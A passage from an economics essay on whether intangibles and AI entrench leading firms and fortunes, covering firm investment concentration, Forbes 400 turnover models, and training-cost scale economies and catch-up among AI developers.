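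Intangibles harm challengers because some firms can use them better than others. If most firms became better at using them, higher profits would encourage more firms to innovate, and growth could rise.

### A few hundred firms do most of the investing

Investment in software and research is very unequal. *The Intangible Divide* (Bessen and Wang, 2024) uses confidential US Census surveys covering roughly 2008 to 2018. The 250 largest investors in research and development (R&D) accounted for over 80% of R&D investment, and the 250 largest investors in software for about two-thirds of software investment. Over 90% of firms reported no investment of either kind in a given year, including many in industries where some rivals invested heavily. Among the leading investors of 2018 that were in the data a decade earlier, over half had already been in the top 250.

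Cheaper software did not help smaller firms catch up with the top 250 in software investment. Software prices fell by 16% between 2008 and 2018, while investment rose by 48% among the top 250 firms and by only 6% among all others. Bessen and Wang think that smaller firms hold back because a rival's heavy investment is likely to make their own innovations obsolete. Dollar General, a discount chain with many small shops, advertised online for 18 software developers between 2013 and 2018, while Walmart advertised for 4,131. Better systems might let Dollar General stock a wider range, but many of the added products would compete with Walmart's.

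The survey data fit this explanation. When rivals' investment is one standard deviation higher, small firms that invest at all spend roughly half as much. Large firms tend to invest more when their rivals do, probably because they have the staff to learn from other firms' research. To test for cause and effect, Bessen and Wang used tax changes that altered the cost of rivals' R&D. They found a slightly larger deterrent effect. They had no comparable test for software, so the causal evidence is stronger for R&D.

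These figures probably understate small firms' use of technology. They cover software that firms record as a long-term asset, most of it for new systems, and leave out free programs and software rented as a service. A firm that rents all its software therefore counts as investing nothing in software. However, manufacturers that bought more professional and technical services were also more likely to invest in their own R&D and software, so outsourcing does not seem to explain the gap.

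### Slower learning from leaders

Challengers can also catch up by learning what leaders do. Akcigit and Ates (2019) argue in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* that this process has slowed. They start from ten American trends, most dating from about 1980. For example, concentration, markups and profits have risen, while firm entry has fallen and firms' growth rates have become less dispersed.

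In their model, every market has a leader and a follower, which represents all the other firms. Both do research, and the follower also has some chance each year of catching up by learning from the leader. If that chance is 10%, half of all followers catch up in about seven years; if it is 5%, this takes 13 or 14 years. When followers learn more slowly, more markets have a leader that is well ahead and can charge a high markup. Evenly matched firms also innovate harder at first, because a lead will last longer, so productivity growth can rise before it falls. De Ridder's model predicts the same pattern, so the pattern cannot show which explanation is right.

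Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, compared slower diffusion with other possible causes, including higher entry costs and changes in corporate taxes and research subsidies. Only slower diffusion could reproduce all the trends in their model. The explanation also has some support outside the model. The productivity gap between the top 5% of firms and the rest widened across a group of countries in the 2000s, although researchers found no such divergence in the Netherlands. Patenting has also become more concentrated in the United States. Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), in *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, point to patent hoarding, and a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute describes large firms buying promising patents and then stifling the technology, as Gilbert and Newbery predicted.

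The main objection is that "diffusion" in this model is only a probability of catching up. Stronger patents, private customer data and complicated software would all lower that probability, so a good fit shows that followers are catching up less often but not why. One possible reason, suggested by De Ridder, is that followers earn less from research when efficient incumbents can undercut them on price. Other economists attribute the fall in entry to slower labour force growth, or argue that low interest rates encourage leaders to invest more than followers.

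The effect of a new technology on followers depends on what is holding them back. A technology that is easy to copy should help them if the obstacle is patents or secrecy, but may help little if they lack the ability to use complex systems well.

### Technologies that preserve or destroy skills

In a 1986 study of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished technologies that build on existing firms' skills from those that make these skills obsolete. Incumbents usually introduced the first kind and became more secure, while new firms usually introduced the second, and their industries became more turbulent. Jet aircraft were a major advance, but established carriers could still use their routes, maintenance organisations and trained crews. Diesel locomotives, by contrast, made the skills of steam locomotive builders obsolete. By the late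 1950s, Baldwin and Lima, two of the three leading American steam builders, had left the business, and General Motors led the market.

A new technology can make some firms' skills obsolete while leaving other firms' skills useful. When television arrived, radio makers already knew how to design, produce and sell home electronics. Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons found that American radio manufacturers entered the television industry earlier than other firms, survived longer and came to dominate it.

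Other assets can protect a firm after its technical skills lose their value. Mary Tripsas found that typesetting-machine makers such as Mergenthaler Linotype survived changes that made their engineering knowledge obsolete, partly because printers still wanted the firms' proprietary fonts. In hard disk drives, by contrast, incumbents kept their technical advantage but still moved too late. An incumbent's skills alone therefore don't reliably predict whether it will keep its position, because its incentives and other assets also matter.

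### Early entry and later shakeouts

New industries often attract many firms and then lose most of them. There were around 270 American car makers in 1909 and only a handful by the 1940s, although output had grown enormously. Klepper explained such shakeouts by arguing that process improvements are worth more to larger firms. Suppose an improvement costs $1 million a year and saves $10 per car. A firm that makes 200,000 cars a year saves $2 million and should invest, but one that makes 50,000 saves only $500,000 and should not.

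Early entrants have had more time to grow, so more improvements are worth making for them. Their costs fall further, prices fall too, and eventually new firms cannot enter at a profit. The smallest and least capable firms leave. In Klepper's account, modest differences in size and starting date compound until they cause a shakeout, even without a dramatic invention or anticompetitive conduct. Studies of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin support this account, as early entrants generally survived longer and innovated more.

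This process weakens when a market is made up of separate niches. The American laser industry went more than 30 years without a shakeout. Different uses required different lasers, so no producer could spread the cost of one improvement over the whole market, and entrants could keep starting in new niches.

### Electrification and information technology

In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau compared electrification and information technology, which each transformed most of the economy. They dated electrification from 1894 to 1930, starting just before hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls became available. They dated the information technology era from 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor. Electricity spread more evenly across industries, but the price of computing fell much faster.

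Jovanovic and Rousseau measured entry as the share of stock market value belonging to companies newly listed that year. It was high in both eras and lower in the decades between them. In an earlier paper, *Why Wait?* (2001), they found that companies listing in the 1990s were about as young as those listing at the end of the nineteenth century, and younger than any group since the First World War. As a rough guide to how young firms performed, they compared small listed companies with large ones, and the small ones tended to gain ground in both eras.

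All three measures have drawbacks. A newly listed company is not always a new business, and several giants that listed around 1900 were mergers of existing companies. Small firms are not always young. Investors also overvalued many internet companies in the late 1990s. Still, by all three measures, both technologies created openings for new firms.

Among American businesses as a whole, by contrast, the rate of new entry fell during the computer era. New firms made up 13.8% of all firms in 1980, and De Ridder finds that this share had fallen by 5.8 percentage points by 2016. Most new businesses, such as small shops and restaurants, never threaten a national leader. Microsoft and Amazon, which did, were only two entrants. Turnover at the top therefore depends more on whether a few exceptional challengers can grow than on how many firms start.

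Electrification and computing both seem to have opened industries to new firms for a time, after which the winners kept their positions for a long time. Electrification overlapped with the founding of a generation of industrial firms that was still prominent in 2018. The chance of displacing an industry leader fell after 2000, once the early winners of the computer era had grown large. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and other changes happened during the same periods.

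### When a technology displaces leaders

A challenger needs an advantage that the incumbent cannot or will not match, and enough time to grow before the incumbent responds. The table restates the theories and cases as conditions for AI.

| Leaders are more exposed when | What this would mean for AI |
|---|---|
| The new product destroys profits they already earn | AI agents replace workers for whom a software company charges a fee per user, so selling agents would shrink its main business |
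| Their skills and other assets lose value | Customers no longer need a leader's specialist staff, software or sales network, even with AI added to them |
| Challengers can obtain the technology on similar terms | Start-ups can rent frontier models at the prices large firms pay, or use open-weight models that are nearly as good |
| Know-how spreads quickly | Ordinary firms soon learn to use AI as well as the best ones, or developers copy a leading model's abilities through distillation |
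| Large firms gain little extra from each improvement | Different uses need different AI products, so no firm can spread its development costs over all of them |
| They cannot buy the challenger or its technology | Competition authorities block such purchases, or founders refuse to sell |

Equal access to AI is not enough for a start-up to displace a leading firm. If a start-up can rent the same model as an insurer, lack of access no longer holds it back, but the model gives it no advantage over the insurer, which still has its customers and data. The start-up would also need the insurer to hold back from using the model, perhaps because automation threatens a profitable part of its business, or to be too poorly organised to use it well.

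The conditions can also hold in one part of the economy and fail in another. AI could be very expensive to develop, which would protect the leading developers, but cheap to rent, which would help challengers in the industries that use it. Conversely, open-weight models could weaken the developers' position while large firms elsewhere make better use of AI than their smaller rivals.

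## How large fortunes last, shrink and are replaced

Most very large fortunes begin as a stake in a single company, so when leading firms are replaced, the richest people tend to change too. But a fortune can outlast its company's lead if the owners sell their stake. The Vanderbilt fortune came from railroads. *The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) notes that six generations later, a family office (a private company that manages one family's investments) was still multiplying one branch's part of it. A fortune can also disappear while the company behind it prospers, if the owner sells early, gives the shares away or leaves them to many heirs.

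### How quickly the richest Americans change

*Forbes* magazine has ranked the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, and most research on turnover among fortunes uses its list. *Wealth Shares in the Long Run* (Zheng, 2019) reports that about 10% of members drop off each year. Only about 20% of the people on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list.

The yearly figure overstates how many people leave for good. If 10% of the members left permanently each year, only about 2% of the original group would remain after 36 years, compared with Zheng's 20%. Part of the gap arises because Zheng's figure includes relatives who took a member's place, but many people also return to the list. Korom and colleagues found that 19% of the 1,488 people who appeared on it between 1982 and 2013 dropped off at least twice, so they must have returned in between. The risk of dropping off is also uneven,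 because members just above the cut-off can fall off after one poor year, unlike the very richest.

A survival share of 20% over 36 years implies that an average of about 4.4% of the remaining families dropped out each year. At that rate, half of the original families would be gone in 15 or 16 years. The 388 largest American industrial firms of 1955 left the top group more slowly, at 2.4% a year. The comparison is rough because the firms' record covers 63 years, though the two groups are almost the same size. Still, the rate for family fortunes is about nine times the 0.5% a year that would count as a freeze.

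### How newcomers raise the top group's share

A small example shows how the three terms in Gomez's decomposition work. Suppose the economy's total wealth is constant and nobody dies. The three richest people hold 100, 60 and 40, or 200 in all. A year later, the same three hold 110, 60 and 20, while an outsider's wealth has grown from 30 to 50, putting them in third place.

The top three now hold 110 + 60 + 50 = 220, up 20 from before. The within term is the change in the original three's wealth, which fell from 200 to 190, so it is −10. The between term is the newcomer's 50 minus the 20 still held by the person who dropped out, or +30. The top group's share of wealth has grown by a tenth, although its original members together lost money.

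If the richest person then died and left 55 to each of two children, the top three would hold 60, 55 and 55, a total of 170. The fall of 50 would count toward the demography term.

In the Forbes 400 data, Gomez traces half of the recent increase in wealth concentration to the between term. Zheng attributes about half of the rise since 2006 to newcomers, but over 80% of the rise since 1986. Much of the disagreement comes from how each method treats people after they join the list. Suppose a founder joins the list with a fortune of 50 and has 200 ten years later. Gomez counts the founder's arrival in the between term and the later gain of 150 in the within term, because by then the founder is an existing member. Zheng follows only the people who were on the list at the start, so all 200 counts as new money.

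In Zheng's version, old fortunes have pulled away by themselves only slightly. The wealth of existing Forbes 400 members grew by 6.3% a year over the long run, compared with 5.7% for all household wealth. That advantage alone would have raised the Forbes 400's share of American wealth from 0.9% in 1986 to 1.1% in 2018, when the actual share was 2.8%.

### Average growth and dispersion

Greater dispersion can increase both concentration and turnover. Higher average growth also increases concentration, but it keeps existing members in place.

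The mathematics in the 2019 version of Gomez's paper lets us compare the two effects. Let μ be the average yearly growth of top fortunes minus the growth of total wealth, and let ν be the standard deviation of growth across those fortunes. The tail index, ζ, measures how quickly the number of people falls as wealth rises. If ζ is 2, a quarter as many people have at least $2 billion as have at least $1 billion; if it is 1.5, about 35% as many do. A lower ζ means more inequality.

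Overtaking adds approximately

½(ζ − 1)ν²

to the yearly growth of the top group's share. With Gomez's rounded values of 1.5 for ζ and 27% for ν, this comes to 1.8% a year, not far below the 2.3% measured in the Forbes data. In the long run the distribution settles where overtaking exactly offsets the slower average growth of existing fortunes, which happens when

ζ = 1 − 2μ/ν²

This requires μ to be negative. If top fortunes outgrew the economy for ever, their share would never stop rising.

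The same model gives the average time before a member first drops out, ignoring deaths. The logarithm of a member's wealth is on average 1/ζ above that of the cut-off, and it drifts down relative to the economy by ½ν² − μ a year. Dividing 1/ζ by this yearly drift gives the average stay. The ½ν² appears because a percentage gain doesn't make up for an equal percentage loss. For example, a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves the owner with 75% of the original sum.

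| Illustrative economy | μ | ν | ζ | Share of wealth held by the top 1% | Average years before first dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2% | 20% | 2.0 | 10% | 12.5 |
| Higher average growth | −1% | 20% | 1.5 | 22% | 22 |
| More dispersion | −2% | 27% | 1.55 | 20% | 11 |

One additional point of average growth roughly doubles the share held by the top 1%, and so does the additional dispersion. But the extra growth also almost doubles the time that members stay in the top 1%, while the extra dispersion shortens it a little. So a technology would slow turnover if it raised the returns on all large fortunes alike, as full automation might, but not if it enriched some owners and ruined others.

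Evidence since the 1980s gives some support to the worry about entrenchment. Gomez finds that overtaking added 3.2% a year to the top group's share in the 1980s but only 1.5% in the 2010s. About half of the decline came from lower dispersion (ν fell from 28% to 23%), and the other half came from wider gaps between fortunes (ζ fell from 1.8 to 1.4), which meant a newcomer needed more luck to reach the top. In the model, the proportion of members replaced over a short period depends on ζ times ν, which fell by about 36%.

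Gomez also finds that households entering the top tended to be more innovative than those they displaced, and that displacement was higher in periods of more innovation. Most displacement happened within industries, rather than between them, as when technology fortunes replace oil fortunes. No comparable list exists for earlier decades, so Gomez estimates displacement from the dispersion of company returns. The estimate peaks in the Great Depression, stays low through the war and the post-war boom, and peaks again in the 1980s and 1990s. Economic collapse can therefore produce turnover as well as rapid innovation can, so a high rate is not always a sign of a healthy economy.

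### Founders arrive, heirs stay

Inheriting a fortune has become a less common way to get onto the list. According to Korom and colleagues, 58% of members in 1982 had inherited their fortunes, compared with 33% in 2013. Thirty members owed their place to the du Pont chemical fortune in 1982, and none did by 1998. The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh, whose work Korom and colleagues summarise, found that the share of members who were the first generation in their family to run their business rose from 40% in 1982 to 69% in 2011. The share whose businesses relied heavily on technology rose from about 7% to about 26%.

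As a result, the largest fortunes became younger. Korom and colleagues date each fortune from the founding of the company behind it, and find that the average age fell from 97 years in 1982 to 48 in 2013. America's largest industrial firms got older over a longer period that includes those decades. The two trends probably differ because the shares of old companies have spread among many heirs and outside investors, whereas founders of young companies often still own large stakes.

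Once on the list, however, heirs are less likely than founders to drop off. Korom and colleagues estimated that heirs' yearly risk of dropping off was about 40% lower, holding wealth, age, industry, the age of the fortune and other characteristics equal. If founders had a constant yearly risk of 10%, for example, about 12% of them would stay on the list for 20 years, compared with about 28% of heirs. Having relatives on the list also lowered the risk, except in the few families with more than about ten members on it.

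Heirs still tended to slide down the ranking, losing about three places a year relative to founders. In the random growth model's terms, heirs' fortunes grow more slowly on average, but their growth varies less. Founders are more likely both to climb and to fall sharply. Zheng finds a related pattern, in which recent arrivals' wealth grows faster than that of older groups, and its growth slows as the household ages.

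Korom and colleagues conclude that families last because they keep control of companies and have access to sophisticated financial advice. That is plausible, but their statistical model does not measure whether families used trusts or family offices. Selection may also explain some of the heirs' advantage. An heir can appear on the list only if the family fortune has already survived being passed down, and families whose money ran out before 1982 never enter the data. Heirs also had no advantage among relatively young fortunes, those about 39 years old.

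Technology fortunes do not seem unusually fragile in these data. After accounting for the other characteristics, the risk for members whose wealth came from computing was not reliably different from the risk for those whose wealth came from retail. But this estimate is based on a fairly small group, since computing fortunes made up only 3% of the 1982 list and 12% of the 2012 list.

### What preserves a fortune

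A fortune can grow and still drop off the *Forbes 400*, because the minimum needed to make the list also rises. That minimum went from $1.7 billion in 2016 to $4.4 billion in 2026, an increase of about 10% a year (Καραγεώργου 2026). If it kept rising at that rate, someone who had $3.4 billion in 2016, twice the minimum, and whose fortune grew by 5% a year would drop off after about 15 years. People who drop off can still be very rich, since 590 American billionaires were below the 2026 minimum.

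The economist Thomas Piketty has argued that all large fortunes, inherited or not, grow at very high rates because the return on capital exceeds the growth of the economy. Large investors may also get better returns than small ones, since they can afford specialist advice and wait longer for their money. Zheng's gap of 0.6 percentage points a year between existing members and all households is modest compared with Piketty's claim. But it understates investment returns because it was measured after spending, taxes and gifts.

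Saving is also easier with a larger fortune. A household that spends $50 million a year uses up 5% of a $1 billion fortune but 0.5% of a $10 billion one. With a return of 7%, the smaller fortune grows by 2% a year and the larger by 6.5%. Larger fortunes can therefore grow faster even if every investor earns the same return.

Trusts and holding companies preserve a family's fortune partly by limiting what family members can do with it. In a trust, trustees manage assets on behalf of the beneficiaries, who may have no right to sell them. Korom and colleagues cite research by the sociologist Brooke Harrington that describes how wealth managers use trusts, offshore banks and shell companies to shield fortunes from taxes and other legal claims. By one estimate from 2007, about 4,000 very wealthy American families had family offices. Keeping shares together also lets a family keep control of its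 business. The Cargill family reportedly still owned about 88% of the agricultural company Cargill, and the heirs of John Dorrance, who invented condensed soup, remained the largest shareholders in Campbell Soup more than a century later.

### What makes fortunes shrink

Most great fortunes come from concentrated holdings, which also destroy many of them. Suppose two fortunes have an average yearly return of 8%, one held in a single company with a standard deviation of 40% and the other in a broad portfolio with a standard deviation of 15%. Subtracting half the variance from the average return gives the typical fortune's yearly growth, which is about zero for the single company and 6.9% for the portfolio. A few owners of single companies do extremely well, which keeps the group's average at 8%, and they are the ones who appear on rich lists. They then have good reason to diversify, but selling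 can mean giving up control of the company.

Twenty-four members dropped off the list in 2023 because their wealth had fallen or had not kept up with the higher minimum. The group had lost $43 billion in a year, and two founders of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX accounted for half of that, according to a summary on Dailymotion. The founders of Snapchat left the same year after their company's share price fell, CBS News reported. Zheng gives an earlier example from the internet boom. Richard Adams joined the list in 1997, reached 174th place with $1.4 billion, and dropped off after 2000.

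Division among heirs is slower but more predictable. If a family divides its fortune equally among three children every 30 years, each heir's share shrinks by the equivalent of 3.6% a year. A family that paid the top US federal estate tax rate of 40% in full at the same interval would lose 1.7% a year. Large families can therefore drop off the list without paying any tax. A $12 billion fortune split three ways leaves each heir with $4 billion, just under the 2026 minimum, although the family as a whole is as rich as before and may still vote its shares together.

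Families can reduce their taxes by planning or by moving. California's two richest residents left the state over a proposed wealth tax, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Kaliforniya'daki milyarder göçü Forbes'un haritasını nasıl değiştirdi?* (2026). A state tax that residents can avoid by moving will change the national wealth ranking less than you would expect from its rate.

Giving can remove even a very large fortune from the Forbes 400. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, as 虎嗅网 reports in *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026). The six on the Forbes 400 have an estimated $15.5 billion each. If they gave away 80% at that valuation, each would keep $3.1 billion and fall below the list's minimum. Pledges don't reduce a fortune until the donors act on them, and in the meantime the shares they still hold can rise in value.

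Finally, a fortune can drop off a rich list without shrinking, because newcomers overtake it. Korom and colleagues found that when the average real wealth of the list they studied grew by 1%, a member's risk of dropping off rose by about 2%. By that estimate, growth of 15% would make the risk about 37% higher than in a year without growth. Owners whose assets lag behind in a boom are therefore at risk of losing their place.

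### The Forbes 400 in 2026

Forbes published its 2026 list in September. The 400 richest Americans had a combined $8 trillion, $1.4 trillion more than a year earlier, according to CultureMap Houston's *Houston oil tycoon is city's richest billionaire for 2026, Forbes finds* (2026).

The Forbes 400 had 34 newcomers. The richest, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Forbes 400'ün en zengin yeni üyesi* (2026), was Greg Brockman, the co-founder and president of OpenAI, who entered in 45th place with $25.5 billion. According to 虎嗅网, another 14 founders of AI companies joined, including the six from Anthropic and Brett Adcock. Adcock's four-year-old robot company, Figure AI, had little revenue but had made him worth an estimated $23.4 billion. Steven Hao of Cognition, which makes an AI programming agent, was the youngest person on the list at 30. The other newcomers included founders and executives from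 older industries such as car accessories and transport.

AI accounted for a large share of the newcomers in 2026, but their total number was ordinary. Korom and colleagues' data include about 1,088 people who joined after the first *Forbes* list, an average of 35 a year from 1983 to 2013. That average is probably somewhat inflated, because *Forbes* was still discovering existing fortunes in the early years. The 2025 list had only 14 first-time members, according to Oninvest's *Trading, AI, gas exports* (2025), so 2026 looks exceptional mainly in comparison with the year before.

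Departures from the list also suggest that turnover has recently been no faster than in the past, and perhaps slower, though two or three lists are too few to establish a trend. Because the list has a fixed number of places, at least 34 people (8.5%) must have left in 2026, plus one for every former member who returned. Nairametrics (2025) reported that more than 90% of the previous year's members kept their places in 2025, so fewer than 10% left. From 1982 to 2013, an average of about 12% left each year, including those who died or left temporarily.

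The boom did more for people who were already very rich. Elon Musk's wealth rose by about $480 billion to $908 billion, mainly because his rocket company, SpaceX, rose in value and listed on the stock market, according to Καραγεώργου. His gain was about a third of the list's total gain. The 20 richest Americans gained nearly $1 trillion and held half of the list's wealth. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, owed part of their gains to its AI products, so AI was enriching established owners as well as newcomers.

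By comparison, Brockman, Adcock, Hao and the six Anthropic founders had about $148 billion between them, less than a third of Musk's gain. Published estimates for three other newcomers add $18 billion. Even if the remaining 22 had each been as rich as Adcock, all 34 newcomers would have held about $680 billion, under half of the increase in the list's total. The true figure must be far lower if most of them entered near the minimum. Existing members' gains therefore made up most of the increase in dollars. Gomez's full decomposition would also subtract the growth of the whole economy's wealth. If Zheng's pattern holds, the newcomers may contribute more later, because their fortunes tend to grow fastest in the years after they arrive.

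Six of the new places on the *Forbes* 400 are precarious because they all depend on Anthropic's valuation. *Forbes* assumed that each Anthropic founder owned about 1.6% of a company worth $965 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic六创始人登福布斯400富豪榜，人均约155亿美元* (2026). At the $380 billion valuation that investors had accepted in February, reported in QOSHE's *Meet The 45 AI Newcomers To Forbes' 2026 Billionaires List* (2026), each stake would have been worth about $6 billion. All six founders would drop below the list's current minimum if the valuation fell below about $275 billion.

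Counts of new billionaires are easier to find than counts of displaced ones, but they don't measure displacement. Q Radio reported that *Forbes* added 390 people to its 2026 list of the world's billionaires, 45 of whom made their money in AI. The list's cut-off stays at $1 billion, so a new arrival does not push anyone off, and a rising stock market can lengthen the list without any turnover. Estimates for 2025 by the Swiss bank UBS, reported by Fortune (2025), show new and established fortunes growing together. In the United States, 87 people became self-made billionaires, with a combined $171.9 billion. Six established technology billionaires gained $171 billion over the same period.

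### What rich lists get wrong

*Forbes* estimates wealth from company filings, court records, property and interviews. It values private companies by comparing their revenue or profits with those of similar listed companies. Korom and colleagues report that when American tax researchers compared *Forbes* estimates with the estates of people on its list who had died, the values declared for tax were on average about half those in the magazine. Part of the gap is probably because *Forbes* misses some debts, which are harder to find than assets, and counts a couple's assets together. Executors also have a reason to declare low values.

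Overstating every fortune by the same factor would not change the *Forbes* ranking, but errors that vary from person to person can. Near the cut-off, a mistake of a few per cent can remove somebody one year and restore them the next, which makes turnover look faster than it is. People can also mislead the magazine. Michigan Public (2021) reported *Forbes*'s claim that Donald Trump used an invented persona in 1985 to lie about a transfer of wealth from his father. *Forbes* says it wrongly removed his father from the list and listed Donald alone.

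Hidden wealth is a more serious problem for the study of entrenchment. A founder's stake in a listed company is public, but heirs tend to own many kinds of assets, some of them through trusts. The tax researchers found 26 people who had never appeared on the list even though their estates were large enough. An inherited fortune may seem to shrink when it moves from one listed company into many less visible investments, so the list may overstate the decline of old money.

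*Forbes*'s rules about whom to include also affect turnover on its list. It sometimes attributes a family's wealth to one person and sometimes divides it among relatives, so a change in this practice can add or remove several members without any change in ownership. The list also excludes people who are not American citizens, such as Anthropic's seventh co-founder, who is Canadian, and Ilya Sutskever, an Israeli-Canadian co-founder of OpenAI who has said his stake in the company is worth $7 billion. Both were rich enough to join, so the list slightly understates how many new fortunes AI has created.

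## Scale economies in building AI

Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost. In De Ridder's model of intangibles, such costs favour efficient incumbents and discourage entry. Whether they also favour the leading AI developers depends mainly on how quickly and cheaply a follower can build an equally good model.

### Training costs and running costs

Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to train. A developer with a billion users has to recover $10 from each, while one with 100 million users has to recover $100. If the two models are equally good, the smaller firm cannot match the larger one's price without losing money. But if a follower with 100 million users can reach the same quality later for $1 billion, it also needs to recover only $10 from each. The leader still has ten times as many users, but this no longer gives it a lower training cost per user, so its only remaining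 advantage is having the model earlier.

Every answer also uses chips and electricity, so each user adds a running cost. The table uses assumed costs of $50 a year for a user who mostly chats with the model and $500 for one who gives long tasks to agents.

| Developer | Training cost | Users | Training cost per user | Total cost per light user | Total cost per heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
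| Leader | $10 billion | 1 billion | $10 | $60 | $510 |
| Smaller rival | $10 billion | 100 million | $100 | $150 | $600 |
| Late follower | $1 billion | 100 million | $10 | $60 | $510 |

The smaller rival's cost is 2.5 times the leader's with light users, but only 18% higher with heavy users. Use is getting heavier. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), agents raise the intensity of use by orders of magnitude because they use far more tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) per task. Heavier use reduces the benefit of spreading training costs over many users. But running models also has scale economies, since a busy service can process many requests together and keep its chips in use around the clock.

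In the example, the developer also pays for training only once, but in practice it has to pay for the next model within months. If it can charge a premium only while it is ahead, say for three months, it must collect about $3.30 a month from each of a billion users, or $33 a month from each of 100 million, to recover the training cost. Fast imitation therefore lowers the price of older capabilities, but it also makes a large customer base more valuable to any developer trying to pay for being first.

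### The case for natural monopoly

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two. If two developers each spend $10 billion to serve half the market, the second $10 billion mostly duplicates the first. The potential market is also very large, because one general model can draft contracts, write software and teach algebra. They expected intense competition among less capable models, which cost less to train.

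The argument holds only if followers' costs stay high, buyers want the best model available rather than one that is good enough for the job, and buyers treat rival models as close substitutes. If they don't see the models as close substitutes, a second developer can survive by selling to customers who prefer its product.

Finally, the fixed cost has to be large relative to the market. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, six developers that each spend $10 billion a year on training can break even. If each has to spend $30 billion to keep up, only two can. In earlier work, Sutton showed that when spending improves quality, a growing market can lead to bigger budgets rather than more firms. AI budgets are growing. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology firms will raise their capital spending from $400 billion in 2025 to $660 billion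 in 2026, though much of that pays for data centres that serve customers rather than for training.

### Entry and prices so far

The market has so far moved away from monopoly. The number of language model developers rose fivefold, as noted earlier, and the OECD's count of active text models rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026. The OECD also tracks the best performance available at each price, which it calls the AI Economic Frontier. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight, including technology giants and specialised newcomers. Models typically stayed on the frontier for only a few months.

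The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. A natural monopolist with a secure position would have had little reason to cut prices that fast.

Neither result shows that eight firms compete for the top. A model can be on the economic frontier because it is the best cheap one, so the count mixes leaders in capability with leaders in value. A model may also lose its place to its own developer's next release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example from a combined benchmark index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first public model to reach a score of 323, in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach 337, in September, and its Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 in early December. Other developers may have led at times in between.

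In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found frequent turnover among the leading AI developers and models. They analysed usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software can send requests to many developers' models. The result probably overstates turnover in the whole market, because people who buy through a marketplace have chosen the place where switching is easiest. Most firms concentrated their use on one model. More firms were using several models than before, but Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than a lasting habit of using several.

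Their data also suggest that buyers do not treat models as interchangeable. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Their share of all tokens still stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. No single model was the favourite for every use. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had earlier found that new models gain most of their users within weeks. It also found that some models take users mainly from rivals while others bring in new demand, and that applications often use several models at once.

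These differences between products help a second or third developer survive. They also make the leader harder to displace, since a follower that matches it on benchmarks and charges a tenth as much still doesn't win most of its customers. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper by economists at the Toulouse School of Economics, reaches a similar result in theory. In its model, an open competitor attracts the customers who value AI least, while the premium firm keeps those who value it most and cuts its prices for those in the middle. In such a market, a cheap follower can take a large share of usage while the leader keeps most of the revenue.

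A leader also cannot easily gain more scale by cutting prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one. If it is 1.1, a 10% price cut raises usage by about 12% but revenue by only 1%, while the cost of serving customers rises with usage. Demand could respond more over several years, as firms rebuild their work around AI.

Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary a good deal with the method. The Toulouse economists estimate that the price of capability at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by around 90% in 16 months. In a later version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. The average price of available models will fall more slowly than the lowest price for a fixed level of performance. By any of these measures, a developer that stops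 improving its models will soon have little to sell at a good price.

### How followers catch up

Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given capability. If that cost falls by two-thirds every year, matching a $10 billion model costs about $1 billion after two years, but still $7.6 billion after three months. A follower only three months behind therefore can't have got that close by waiting for cheaper methods. It must be spending on something like the leader's scale, or getting some of the leader's results more directly.

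Researchers who change employers take some of those results with them. They know which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't have to repeat the failures. Published research spreads methods more widely. Open weights give other developers even more, because they can start from a finished model and pay only for the additional training they want.

Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, not its weights. At $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens of answers would cost $10 million, a thousandth of the training bill in the example. The follower still needs a capable model to start from and its own chips to train on the answers. It also can't distil a model that nobody outside the leading company can use.

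The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The accusation does not show how much of the companies' progress came from distillation, since they also employ strong research teams and publish their own methods.

Open-weight models give the most visible record of how far followers trail, because their release dates are known. For each major release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from China, was 130 days behind in early 2025. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

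By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, only because 29 days had passed without a better open release. The lag rises by a day every day and drops when a new open model appears, so a single reading can mislead. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

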